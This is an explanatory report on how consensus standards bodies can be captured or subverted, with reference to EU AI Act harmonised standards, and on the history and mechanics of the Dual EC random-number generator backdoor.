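# Capture and Subversion of Consensus Standards, and the Risk to AI Safety Standards

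## How consensus standards are made and what AI law asks of them

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, process, service or system so that many organisations can build or test it in the same way. Shipping containers, web addresses and medical devices all depend on standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, which governs European standard-setting, a text counts as a standard only if a recognised body has adopted it, and compliance "is not compulsory". Lawmakers and large buyers still rely on standards, so a few words in a committee's draft can determine what a legal duty requires in practice.

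Most of these committees work by consensus, which means agreement without sustained opposition on important points. Their members come largely from the companies, agencies and laboratories that the standard will affect, so the people who know the most about a subject often have the most to gain from a weak standard. Capture is a lasting bias in the process that favors some participants at the expense of the standard's purpose. Subversion is a deliberate, concealed act that leaves the standard weaker than its users believe. Both risks apply to the first AI safety standards, which committees in Europe and elsewhere are now writing.

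### From proposal to publication

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) set out their procedure for making standards in the 21st edition of their joint *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). Work begins with a proposal, often from a national body, the organisation that represents one country. The committee's participating members, the countries that have taken on a duty to vote, then have 12 weeks to decide. To pass, the proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a promise of experts from four or five of the countries in favour, depending on the size of the committee. A vote against it without a stated reason does not count.

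The experts form a working group and write a draft. National bodies appoint most of them, but they sit in a personal capacity. Their draft then goes to the full committee for at least eight weeks of comment. The committee has to respond to every comment, and new drafts follow until the chair finds consensus or the committee gives up. The chair may skip this stage if the experts already agree, which saves time but removes countries' main chance to argue over the technical content.

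The next stage is the enquiry, a 12-week vote open to every national body, including those that took no part in the work. To pass, a draft needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Countries that did none of the drafting can therefore supply the votes a draft needs to pass. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 20 for and 10 against, and nobody else does. The draft just meets the two-thirds requirement but fails the second, because a third of all votes are negative. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote yes, only a quarter of the votes (10 of 40) are negative and the draft passes.

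A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise it usually goes to a final six-week ballot with the same thresholds. Nobody may change the technical content at this stage, and new comments wait for the next review. Projects that have not reached this point within 36 months lapse automatically, though they can be extended once by up to a year.

The committee reviews a first edition within five years and confirms, revises or withdraws it. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years. The committee may reopen a text earlier, but only if someone persuades it to, so a weakness in the published text can remain for a long time.

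### Individuals, countries and companies

Standards bodies differ in who may take part. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, has no members. Anyone can write a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, and ask a working group to adopt it. The group revises the draft on a public mailing list. If the IETF's technical leadership approves the draft and the wider IETF supports it, it is published as an RFC, the name for documents in the IETF's published series. According to the IETF's own introduction, over 7,000 people take an active part each year, all as individuals, even if their employers pay them to participate. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, 2026), a draft revision of the rules that is not yet in force, keeps this principle. It also has the IETF's area directors check that interest in a new group extends beyond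 a single vendor before they open it. The principle does not prevent one firm from sending many engineers, each of whom takes part as an individual.

The members of ISO are countries, as are the members of CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, which do their AI work together. A company that wants a say in the vote has to go through a national body, which is supposed to take account of all the relevant interests in its country.

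ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, admits companies directly, alongside public administrations, universities and research bodies. But since a 2022 amendment to EU law, only representatives of national standards bodies may accept a European Commission request for a standard, approve the new work needed to fulfil it, or adopt the resulting standard.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency whose staff write standards and guidance, take public comments, and publish without needing the agreement of a membership.

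### Consensus and the chair's discretion

ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial ..." by any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it need not end in unanimity.

Nearly every term in that definition needs interpreting, and ISO/IEC leave this to the committee's chair and secretariat. They decide case by case which interests count as concerned and whether the opposition comes from an important part of them. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they may record the objection and proceed. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can be enough to send a draft to enquiry. From then on, a draft's progress depends on the ballot thresholds, and the sustained opposition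 test no longer applies.

The IETF uses rough consensus, which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains. The chair asks whether the group has truly considered an objection, and has either answered it or made an informed decision that the problem is not serious enough to stop the work. The chair does not decide by counting supporters. If a hundred people support a protocol, five warn that it will congest the network, and nobody answers them, there is no consensus. In Resnick's reverse case, an engineer whose objection has already been answered recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat it. They have no reasons to give when the chair asks, so the chair can still declare rough consensus. An objection stays open if the people who raised it have merely grown tired of arguing or have traded it for a concession elsewhere.

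Resnick's document is informational, not binding, and he concedes that many IETF practices fall short of it. Chairs sometimes treat the loudest hum in the room (the IETF's substitute for a show of hands) as deciding the question.

There are decent reasons for giving chairs this much discretion. A body without members has no electorate, so a head count would favor whoever brought the most people. In a body with members, requiring unanimity would give every delegation a veto. Discretion deals with both problems, but it also gives people a reason to influence the chair or become the chair. Objectors can appeal in both systems, though Resnick admits that an appeals body would struggle to sort out the hardest cases.

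### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU legislators have written much of the bloc's product law by setting "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or serve as a safety component of a medical device.

Article 10 of the Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their data in ways appropriate to the system's purpose, which includes looking for bias in training data and taking steps to reduce it. The Act does not specify what is appropriate in a given case. Davis and Schmidt (2025) write in *Standardised bias?* that lawmakers have in effect outsourced difficult normative questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical.

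The European Commission described the route from there in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in 2025. It runs as follows:

1. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a formal request. For the AI Act it did so in 2023 and replaced the request with an amended one in 2025.
2. CEN and CENELEC accept, and their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers at the time of the reply. They advise on the law but do not vote or draft.
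3. The Commission assesses each finished text against the Act and against its own request.
4. If the text satisfies it, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A provider that follows the cited standard then enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take its system to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

A harmonised standard is one written at the Commission's request for this purpose. Providers may ignore it, but they must then show by other means that they meet the law. That costs more and leaves them less certain of the outcome, so in practice many will treat the standard as mandatory.

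The Commission can therefore refuse a bad standard, but only the committee can change its wording. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice stressed the Commission's duty to monitor standards work in detail. The Commission accepts that duty, but it says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical substance if the procedure is lawful and the content matches the legal requirements. The European Parliament and member states can object after a standard is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

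Davis and Schmidt see advantages in the arrangement. The law can stay general while specialists keep up with the technology, and companies gain legal certainty. But they question whether a consensus on bias exists. A committee that cannot agree may write something too vague to guide anyone. If it forces an answer instead, it may lack the legitimacy to do so. Observers will often find it hard to tell whether a vague clause reflects honest disagreement or successful lobbying.

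### What an AI safety standard contains

AI safety standards mostly prescribe what a developer must do, test and document, rather than setting numerical limits as an electrical standard might. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the main JTC 21 drafts. One covers risk management and requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is when they identify its risks. Another covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Others cover accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, dataset quality, and bias. A quality management standard covers the company's system for coordinating this work, which the AI Act requires to include procedures for reporting serious incidents.

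The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. A code of practice published in July 2025 serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents.

Three bodies matter most in what follows:

- JTC 21 of CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021, writes the European standards for the AI Act (a later section looks at who sits on it).
- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually just SC 42, is the international subcommittee for AI, and European committees can adopt its texts.
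- NIST publishes voluntary guidance in the United States, including a framework for managing AI risk, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI companies on testing and standards.

### Late standards and new deadlines

The European drafts are well behind schedule. A Council of the EU timeline lists an original deadline of April 2025 and a revised one of August 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive enquiry result can skip the formal vote, and that comments from the enquiry will go into the next version. Nannini and colleagues count six drafts on this fast track. ISO and IEC also allow publication straight after the enquiry, but only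 if the text needs no technical change. The European fast track allows a standard to be published unchanged even if someone raised a sound technical objection during the enquiry.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members for enquiry only in May 2026. Adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission reviews a standard after publication. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it has been cited.

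The delay has already changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties were due to start, and postponed them. With its changes, *Article 113* of the AI Act and the related provisions produce this timetable:

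| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans on prohibited practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act applies generally, apart from the provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | Added bans apply to AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
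| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery |

The Commission had proposed tying the start dates for the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. Legislators dropped that link, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes, so the duties will start on fixed dates whether or not the standards are ready. JTC 21 has gained more than a year, but companies that must comply in December 2027 need finished texts well before then, which limits how long the committee can argue over wording.

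## What separates capture and subversion from ordinary influence

Companies with a stake in an AI standard also employ many of the people best able to write it. These specialists know which tests are feasible, which failures appear after release and what a requirement will cost. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) calls some industry participation in AI policy both inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. So interested companies taking part, or even getting what they asked for, is not evidence of capture.

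### What capture requires

The theory of capture comes from the study of government regulators. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the economic literature, gives a broad and a narrow definition, and *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes both. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect state intervention, which would include nearly all lobbying. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that should control them, which leaves out a committee of competing firms.

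Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulation as captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests, by the industry's own intent and action. They ask anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the move. For a technical standard, this means identifying the standard's purpose, showing a departure from it, and linking that departure to a participant's interest.

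The purpose is easier to state for some standards than for others. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can read the public interest from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. For a harmonised standard, one can similarly look to the AI Act and the Commission's request, but a voluntary standard may have only the scope statement its committee adopted. People who all want safe AI may also want other things. Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and collected 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but some experts also named innovation and competitiveness, and a clause that fails one of these goals may serve another.

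Identifying a departure requires an alternative to compare the standard with, such as an earlier draft, a rejected proposal or a stricter standard elsewhere. The alternative must also have been feasible, so leaving out a test that nobody knows how to run doesn't count as a departure.

Theorists disagree about how industry influence must be linked to a harmful outcome to count as capture. Carpenter and Moss require intent, and accept that they will miss some real cases, because they think people allege capture far too easily. Wei and colleagues require only that the outcome result from the influence. The looser test suits standards committees better. Engineers from one industry may sincerely believe that outside testing is a waste of time, and a committee made up of them will write that belief into the standard without anyone plotting. The legal scholar James Kwak calls influence through shared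 assumptions cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss would count it only if firms had deliberately set out to shape those assumptions, but users get the same weak standard either way.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public still gains from the regulation overall, and strong if the public would do better without it or with a complete replacement. The comparison is more complicated for harmonised standards, because the AI Act would still apply without them. A standard that is better than no rules could therefore still be worse than the Act alone, if it gives a presumption of conformity to systems that the Act would otherwise have stopped.

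### Four terms

| Term | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A lasting tilt of a standards process toward some participants' interests and away from the standard's purpose | A purpose, repeated or persistent departures from it, and a participant's actions that helped cause them |
| Subversion | A deliberate and concealed act that makes a standard weaker than its users believe | The weakness, the act, and knowledge on the part of whoever hid it |
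| Vendor dominance | Control of a committee's work by the companies whose products the standard will govern, through numbers, staff time or expertise | Who attended, drafted, edited and chaired |
| Procedural capture | Winning an outcome through timing, scope, membership, chairing or appeals, and not through technical argument | A decision that turned on a procedural move while a technical objection went unanswered |

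Capture can happen entirely in the open, with every company stating what it wants and why. Subversion depends on concealment, but a single act is enough, and whoever does it doesn't have to be a company or even a committee member. The usual example is Dual EC, a random-number generator that NIST standardised and that the US National Security Agency is widely believed to have backdoored.

Vendor dominance describes who controls the work. A committee of vendors can still write a good standard, particularly if the vendors also suffer when products fail. Procedural capture describes how one side won. Critics alleged it when Microsoft's OOXML document format went through ISO. The resulting text can still be sound, in which case the process falls short of capture in the full sense, though the losing side has good reason to distrust the committee's next decision.

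### How industry influence reaches AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a group, so there were slightly more than 17 interviewees. Most worked in research or civil society, two had worked as congressional staff, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in current AI policy. Two authors then coded the transcripts independently.

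Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, the capture of academic research through funding and jobs in 10, and information management, such as withholding facts about a model, in 9. Deference to the technical or social status of industry figures and the capture of the media each came up in 7.

Agenda-setting applies most directly to standards, because companies can supply the default text or measurement. One interviewee complained that firms treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of AI ethics, when it covers only a small part of the problems. A committee that adopts such a metric narrows its standard before debating any thresholds. Dickinson adds that dominant firms often promote rules that match their own internal practices, knowing that smaller rivals will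 struggle to comply.

Only one interviewee suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying or disrupting the work of AI standards bodies. This is weak evidence for or against procedural obstruction, because the study concerned US policy on general-purpose models and its interviewees were not selected at random or for their experience of standards committees. Others said that standards bodies are open to capture, partly because industry has more resources to take part.

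Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Their main worry was weak regulation or none, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Only three discussed the older worry that large firms would use strict rules to keep out competitors. More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for methods of influence in news coverage of large AI events and identified 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. A catalogue of methods is evidence that companies try to influence policy, but it does not establish whether they moved a particular rule away from its purpose.

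### Are consensus committees prone to capture?

The argument that they are has four premises:

1. A weaker standard saves a few companies a lot of money each.
2. The costs fall on many people, each of whom loses little or never learns of the loss.
3. Taking part in a committee costs staff time and travel, often for years.
4. Under a consensus rule, a participant who keeps objecting can delay or block a text.

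If all four hold, the companies will turn up without the public, and the committee will tend to settle on whatever the companies will accept. Dickinson traces the reasoning about concentrated benefits and dispersed costs to the economists George Stigler, Mancur Olson and Sam Peltzman.

Suppose a clause on outside testing would cost five vendors €10 million each, and leaving it out would cost ten million people €20 each through wrongly refused loans. Dropping the clause saves the vendors €50 million and costs the public €200 million. Each vendor can still justify paying an engineer for three years to argue against the clause, but nobody will pay an engineer to defend it just to save €20.

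Concentrated benefits matter less when companies want different things. If a committee is choosing between two vendors' designs, each vendor will look for faults in the other's. AI developers may want the duties to fall on the businesses that deploy their models, and those businesses will object. But rivalry does little to protect a clause that costs every vendor money. Carpenter and Moss similarly argue that firms can unite behind lighter regulation more easily than behind entry barriers, which help some firms and hurt others.

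Whether the harm is dispersed depends on what the standard covers. A buyer notices when a connector does not fit, and large buyers can send their own engineers to the committee. But someone turned down for a job by a biased system may never find out why. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw make roughly this distinction, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They think the European process works well for product compatibility and minimum health and safety protection. They want the Commission to preside over drafting where the interests of affected people conflict directly with the provider's.

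The expense of attendance could in theory work against capture. *A capture theory of committees* (2018) argues that committees can exist partly to make outside influence more expensive, since an outsider has more people to win over. On this view, the best committee is larger when outsiders have more at stake. But a vendor that can supply members does not need to win them over, and extra seats may just give it more places to fill. Numbers are not always a defence against outsiders either. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that an outsider offering incentives to a committee can sometimes manipulate its vote at no cost. For example, the outsider promises each member a large reward for casting a decisive yes vote. Everyone votes yes, so no single vote is decisive and the outsider pays nothing.

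The power to delay is the most doubtful premise, because every participant has it. A consensus rule that lets a vendor hold up a strict clause also lets a consumer group or a lone cryptographer hold up a bad one, so consensus does not favour industry by design. In practice, however, the veto is less useful to those seeking a strict standard. A blocking minority can stop a weak text but cannot by itself produce a strong one. It also has to keep attending, and after failing to resolve an objection, ISO chairs may record it and proceed.

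Whether companies benefit from delaying a standard depends on which rules apply in the meantime. If they have no duties until the standard exists, delay helps those that want to avoid duties. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now start on fixed dates, so delay also hurts companies, because without a standard they can't use it to gain a presumption of conformity. The fixed dates weaken companies' incentive to stall, but they also put pressure on everyone, including the objectors, to accept a poor text before the duties start.

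Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this kind of bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Waiting can select for quality if people with better proposals hold out longer, but it takes time. They find that a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on the result, even without knowing which proposal is better. An IETF chair has a similar role, which is another reason the chair's neutrality matters.

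### Commercial stakes and delay at the IETF

*Standard Setting Committees* (*American Economic Review*, 2012), economist Timothy Simcoe's study of the IETF, provides the best measurement of delay. The details here are from the 2010 manuscript. In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors a design, the designs improve over time, and everyone must agree before one becomes the standard. Some delay is useful because it produces better technology. Delay becomes excessive only if winning brings private benefits and the winner cannot cheaply compensate the losers.

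Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003, of which 2,601 were revised at least once. As the internet became commercial during this period, the share of participants from the private sector rose from about 50% to over 80%. Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the share of email domains on each group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

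A group with more companies might be slow for other reasons, such as harder technology. Simcoe therefore used a comparison group. The IETF also publishes informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. In simplified form, the model is:

days to consensus = α·S + β·C + τ·(S × C) + other factors

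S is 1 for a proposed standard and 0 for the other documents, and C is the commercial share. β measures any delay that commercial groups have on both kinds of document. τ measures the extra delay that they have only on proposed standards.

The main estimate of τ was 7.8 days for each percentage point of commercial participation. Participation rose by about 30 points, so a typical standard took roughly eight months longer. Comparing documents within the same working group gives 5.4 days instead, and allowing for drafts that might switch tracks gives 12.3. These estimates assume that nobody fights over the informational documents, though Simcoe also found a smaller effect, 4.2 days, using standards alone.

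Standards with academic or non-profit authors, who have the least to gain commercially, took a further three to six months. Simcoe suggests that these authors are less able or willing to make concessions because they usually work on one or two standards and cannot trade favours across committees.

Simcoe's finding is good evidence that commercial stakes slow a consensus committee down, but it does not show capture, because Simcoe measured time and not whether the finished standards served their purpose. The companies in the IETF were also often competing over whose technology would win. Companies working on a safety standard may all prefer the same weak clause and agree on it quickly, so a short, friendly process does not guarantee a good text.

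### Two hard cases

A committee might be writing a standard for the logs that AI agents keep, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident, and one vendor might propose the format it already uses. Adoption would give the vendor a year's lead over its rivals. If independent tests also show that the format preserves more of the relevant events than any alternative, at a similar cost, adopting it is not capture. The vendor has a motive and gets what it wants, but the standard still serves its purpose. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* gives a reason to tolerate such self-interest: the prospect of influence can lead an industry group to produce useful information, so making a regulator completely immune to capture is not always best.

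When a committee rightly adopts a vendor's format, whether that is capture depends on the facts. If the vendor held most of the seats and nobody tested the alternatives, the vendor dominated the process and the committee chose well by luck. If the vendor later uses its position to keep a better format out of every revision, that is capture, even though the original choice was right. If the format depends on patents that small providers cannot afford to license, the answer depends on whether the standard's purpose included wide adoption.

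Suppose an interior ministry asks the same committee to add an option that deletes the logs after one day, and says openly that it wants this for covert police work. The committee debates the request, publishes its reasons and adds the option with a warning. The government's request has weakened the standard, but this is not subversion because nobody hid anything. A single decision like this is not capture either, though it may be a bad decision. If the ministry wins such exceptions year after year against the standard's stated purpose, it has captured the process, just as a company could.

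Even an open request is subversion if the ministry knows that the option lets an attacker erase the logs entirely and doesn't disclose this. A milder problem arises if the ministry tells the committee the truth but vendors advertise only that their products meet the standard, because buyers then cannot tell which option they have.

### The problem of proof

Motive is easy to find in standards work, but it proves very little about whether capture occurred. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have since quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected the railroads to do so.

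Looking at who gained from a decision is not a much better way to identify capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which protected existing stations from competition, and later writers attributed the decision to the stations' quiet influence. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a closer look at the record found no sign that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Broadcasters had little need to, since listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision. Moss and Carpenter also describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that regulators in a complex field can seem to favour industry even when they are pursuing the public interest, because they need the industry's information.

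A vague clause in an AI standard could come from capture, haste or ignorance, and these should leave somewhat different traces. Capture should produce weaknesses that favour the same participants across many clauses and that enter the drafts after proposals from those participants. Haste should leave gaps that cluster near a deadline and help nobody in particular. Ignorance should produce flaws that nobody had published when the clause was written, and that the committee fixes once someone does.

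Capture, subversion and ordinary influence are easy to confuse because they leave similar evidence. A company can object for two years and then offer a weak compromise close to the deadline, and the result looks like haste. Subversion is even harder to detect, because a competent saboteur will choose a weakness that looks like an honest mistake. Proving it usually takes a leak, a confession or a technical feature with no innocent explanation.

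The proof needed depends on what it will be used for. Accusing a company or an agency requires evidence of what it did, and an accusation of subversion also requires evidence of what it knew. Reopening a weak clause requires only evidence that the clause is weak.

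## Hidden weaknesses placed in cryptographic standards

Cryptography provides the best evidence of subversion, because researchers can calculate how strong an algorithm is and compare that with its advertised strength. They measure strength in bits. A cipher with an n-bit key should force an attacker to try up to 2^n keys, so each missing bit halves the work. The random-number generator Dual EC and the ciphers GEA-1, used for mobile data, and TEA1, used for professional radio, all turned out to be much weaker than their users believed. The cases differ in who deceived whom and in how strong the evidence is that insiders knew about the weakness.

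### What a random-number generator does

Encryption software needs random numbers for secret keys and for nonces, which are numbers it uses once and often sends unencrypted. Computers can collect only a little physical randomness, so a pseudorandom number generator expands it into as many numbers as the software needs.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes how a pseudorandom number generator works. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. For each request, it calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Neither step involves chance, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, including any used as keys. A secure generator must therefore make it impossible in practice to work out the state from an output.

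### The trapdoor in Dual EC

Dual EC calculates with points on an elliptic curve, which is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. A rule defines how to add points, so one can also multiply a point by a whole number, where 3P means P + P + P. Multiplying is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find k from only P and kP when the numbers are large.

The standard supplies two points, P and Q. If x(...) stands for the x-coordinate of a point, the generator takes its current state s and calculates:

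r = x(sP)

output = x(rQ), with the first 16 bits dropped

next state = x(rP)

In the smallest version these numbers have 256 bits, so each block of output has 240 bits, or 30 bytes. Someone who sees a block can nearly reconstruct the point rQ, but cannot get r from it, and so cannot calculate rP unless they know how P and Q are related.

Suppose the person who supplied the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

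d × (rQ) = r × (dQ) = rP

In a toy example, d is 7 and r is 5. The output reveals 5Q. The attacker multiplies this by 7 to get 35Q, which equals 5P, without needing to find r. The x-coordinate of 5P is the generator's next state.

The 16 dropped bits are only a small obstacle. The attack runs as follows:

1. Take one block of output and put every possible 16-bit value in front of it. This gives 2^16, or 65,536, candidates for x(rQ).
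2. Use the curve's equation to find a matching y for each candidate. About half have none, and the attacker discards them.
3. Multiply each remaining point by d and take the x-coordinate, which is a candidate for the next state.
4. Run the generator from each candidate state and compare the results with other data from the same connection, until one fits.

Anyone who knows d can do this quickly on an ordinary computer, but anyone without it faces a problem that nobody can solve. Some d exists for any two points on these curves, so examining the points cannot show whether anyone knows it. The designers could have ruled out that anyone knew d by deriving Q from a public seed through a published procedure.

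### One text in three standards

Dual EC began in X9, a committee that writes American standards for the financial industry. X9 started work on a random-number standard, X9.82, around 1998. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote NIST's version of the standard, recalls in a 2013 presentation, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that the project made little early progress and became mainly a US government effort, with NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) doing most of the work. The public could not read X9's documents, which made it hard to get comments from academics.

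An ISO/IEC subcommittee was meanwhile drafting a standard that did not include Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. According to Bernstein and colleagues, only the United States objected to the whole document. It called the draft too shallow and attached a 153-page replacement based on X9.82. The replacement included Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO published the standard in 2005 as ISO 18031, with Dual EC included.

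NIST developed its Special Publication 800-90 in parallel with X9's standard, using essentially the same text. It published a draft on 16 December 2005, allowed six and a half weeks for comments, and issued the final version in June 2006. X9 approved its own version in 2007. Neither they nor ISO named an author for Dual EC. *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014), from Project Bullrun, a website that collects research on the generator, finds it unclear whether the X9 and ISO committees knew its origin. A reader in 2007 would have seen three respected bodies endorsing the generator, though all three endorsements went back to one small group of authors.

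NIST revised the standard in March 2007. The first edition let software mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request. That often broke the attack, because an attacker could no longer work out the next state from one visible block. The revision added another update of the state after each request, which made the attack work again if the attacker could guess the extra data. The official reason was to protect the latest output if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done this without repairing the trapdoor. The choice looks suspicious, although an honest engineer could also have made it.

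### Warnings that the committees received

NIST and X9 had plenty of notice. The history by Bernstein and colleagues and Kelsey's own account record these warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | Kelsey asks Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from | Johnson replies that the NSA rejected an openly generated Q |
| 2005 | Niels Ferguson of Microsoft tells X9 about the possible trapdoor | X9 and NIST add an optional way to generate new points and keep the NSA's |
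| March 2006 | Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, shows that the output is biased | NIST leaves the bias in |
| May 2006 | Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improve Gjøsteen's attack and call Dual EC insecure | NIST publishes the standard the next month |
| August 2007 | Ferguson and Dan Shumow describe the trapdoor at a large cryptography conference | NIST keeps the algorithm |
| November 2007 | Bruce Schneier, a security writer, advises readers of *Wired* never to use it | NIST replies that it has no evidence that anyone holds the secret numbers |

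Johnson answered in 2004 that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is what an attacker needs. Johnson added that the NSA had "kyboshed" the alternative and that Johnson was not allowed to discuss it in public. Ten years later, Kelsey wrote about having missed why this mattered.

The bias was a separate flaw from the trapdoor. A good generator's output should look random, but Dual EC dropped too few bits to achieve this. Dropping many more would have removed the bias and also closed the trapdoor. With 128 bits missing, for instance, an attacker would have to try 2^128 candidates instead of 65,536. Gjøsteen's paper arrived after the deadline for comments, but NIST acted on another comment that arrived two days late, and it was still editing the text in May.

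In response to Ferguson's warning, the NSA told X9 that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices to qualify for certification, and that others could reasonably generate their own points. NIST added an appendix on how to do so, but in the same document it advised against using other points, and its certification programme accepted only the NSA's. Vendors needed that certification to sell to the US government, so the option of generating their own points was of no use to them, and Kelsey knows of nobody who used it.

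Some participants knew more than they told the committee. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom took part in the X9 discussions. In January 2005 Certicom filed a provisional patent application that covered ways to exploit the trapdoor and ways to avoid it. Bernstein and colleagues found no sign that the two men reported the trapdoor to X9. Brown later explained that the patent was a quiet way to make the possibility of a trapdoor public. He also mentioned the possibility in a paper of March 2006. The application appeared online in July 2006, but few people noticed its contents until December 2013.

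### NIST's account of its failure

NIST asked outside experts to review the affair, and their reports appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. According to the minutes of Kelsey's briefing, the NSA contributed Dual EC and one other generator, while NIST contributed two generators and concentrated on the kinds that its staff understood. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, wrote that NIST had no elliptic curve experts on staff at the time. In an internal draft, Kelsey stopped partway through a passage on Dual EC, wrote "here's the limit of my competence", and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys".

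Kelsey, in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, lists four causes of the failure:

- NIST relied on the NSA for expertise that it lacked.
- The small group of editors ignored or played down comments from outside.
- Dual EC had a champion in the X9 group, which also wanted existing products to comply with the standard.
- NIST kept poor records and managed the project loosely.

The third cause was the way standards committees make decisions. Felten observes that they work by compromise and will often accept a proposal if one strong-willed member backs it and it "seems harmless". Dual EC seemed harmless because it was one option among several and so slow that few people would choose it. According to Kelsey's 2013 slides, the trapdoor also "didn't seem like a real threat" to X9 members. At least one vendor had already built a product with the original points, and the Defense Department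 was using the algorithm.

NIST also had reasons to trust the NSA. In the 1970s the NSA changed the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard without explaining why, and academics later worked out that the changes had made it stronger. The NSA had also improved a NIST hash function. But Felten notes that it had pushed for a shorter key in the Data Encryption Standard too, and could find no technical reason for this. Because the NSA both protects government data and intercepts other people's messages, it could be expected to sometimes help and sometimes do harm.

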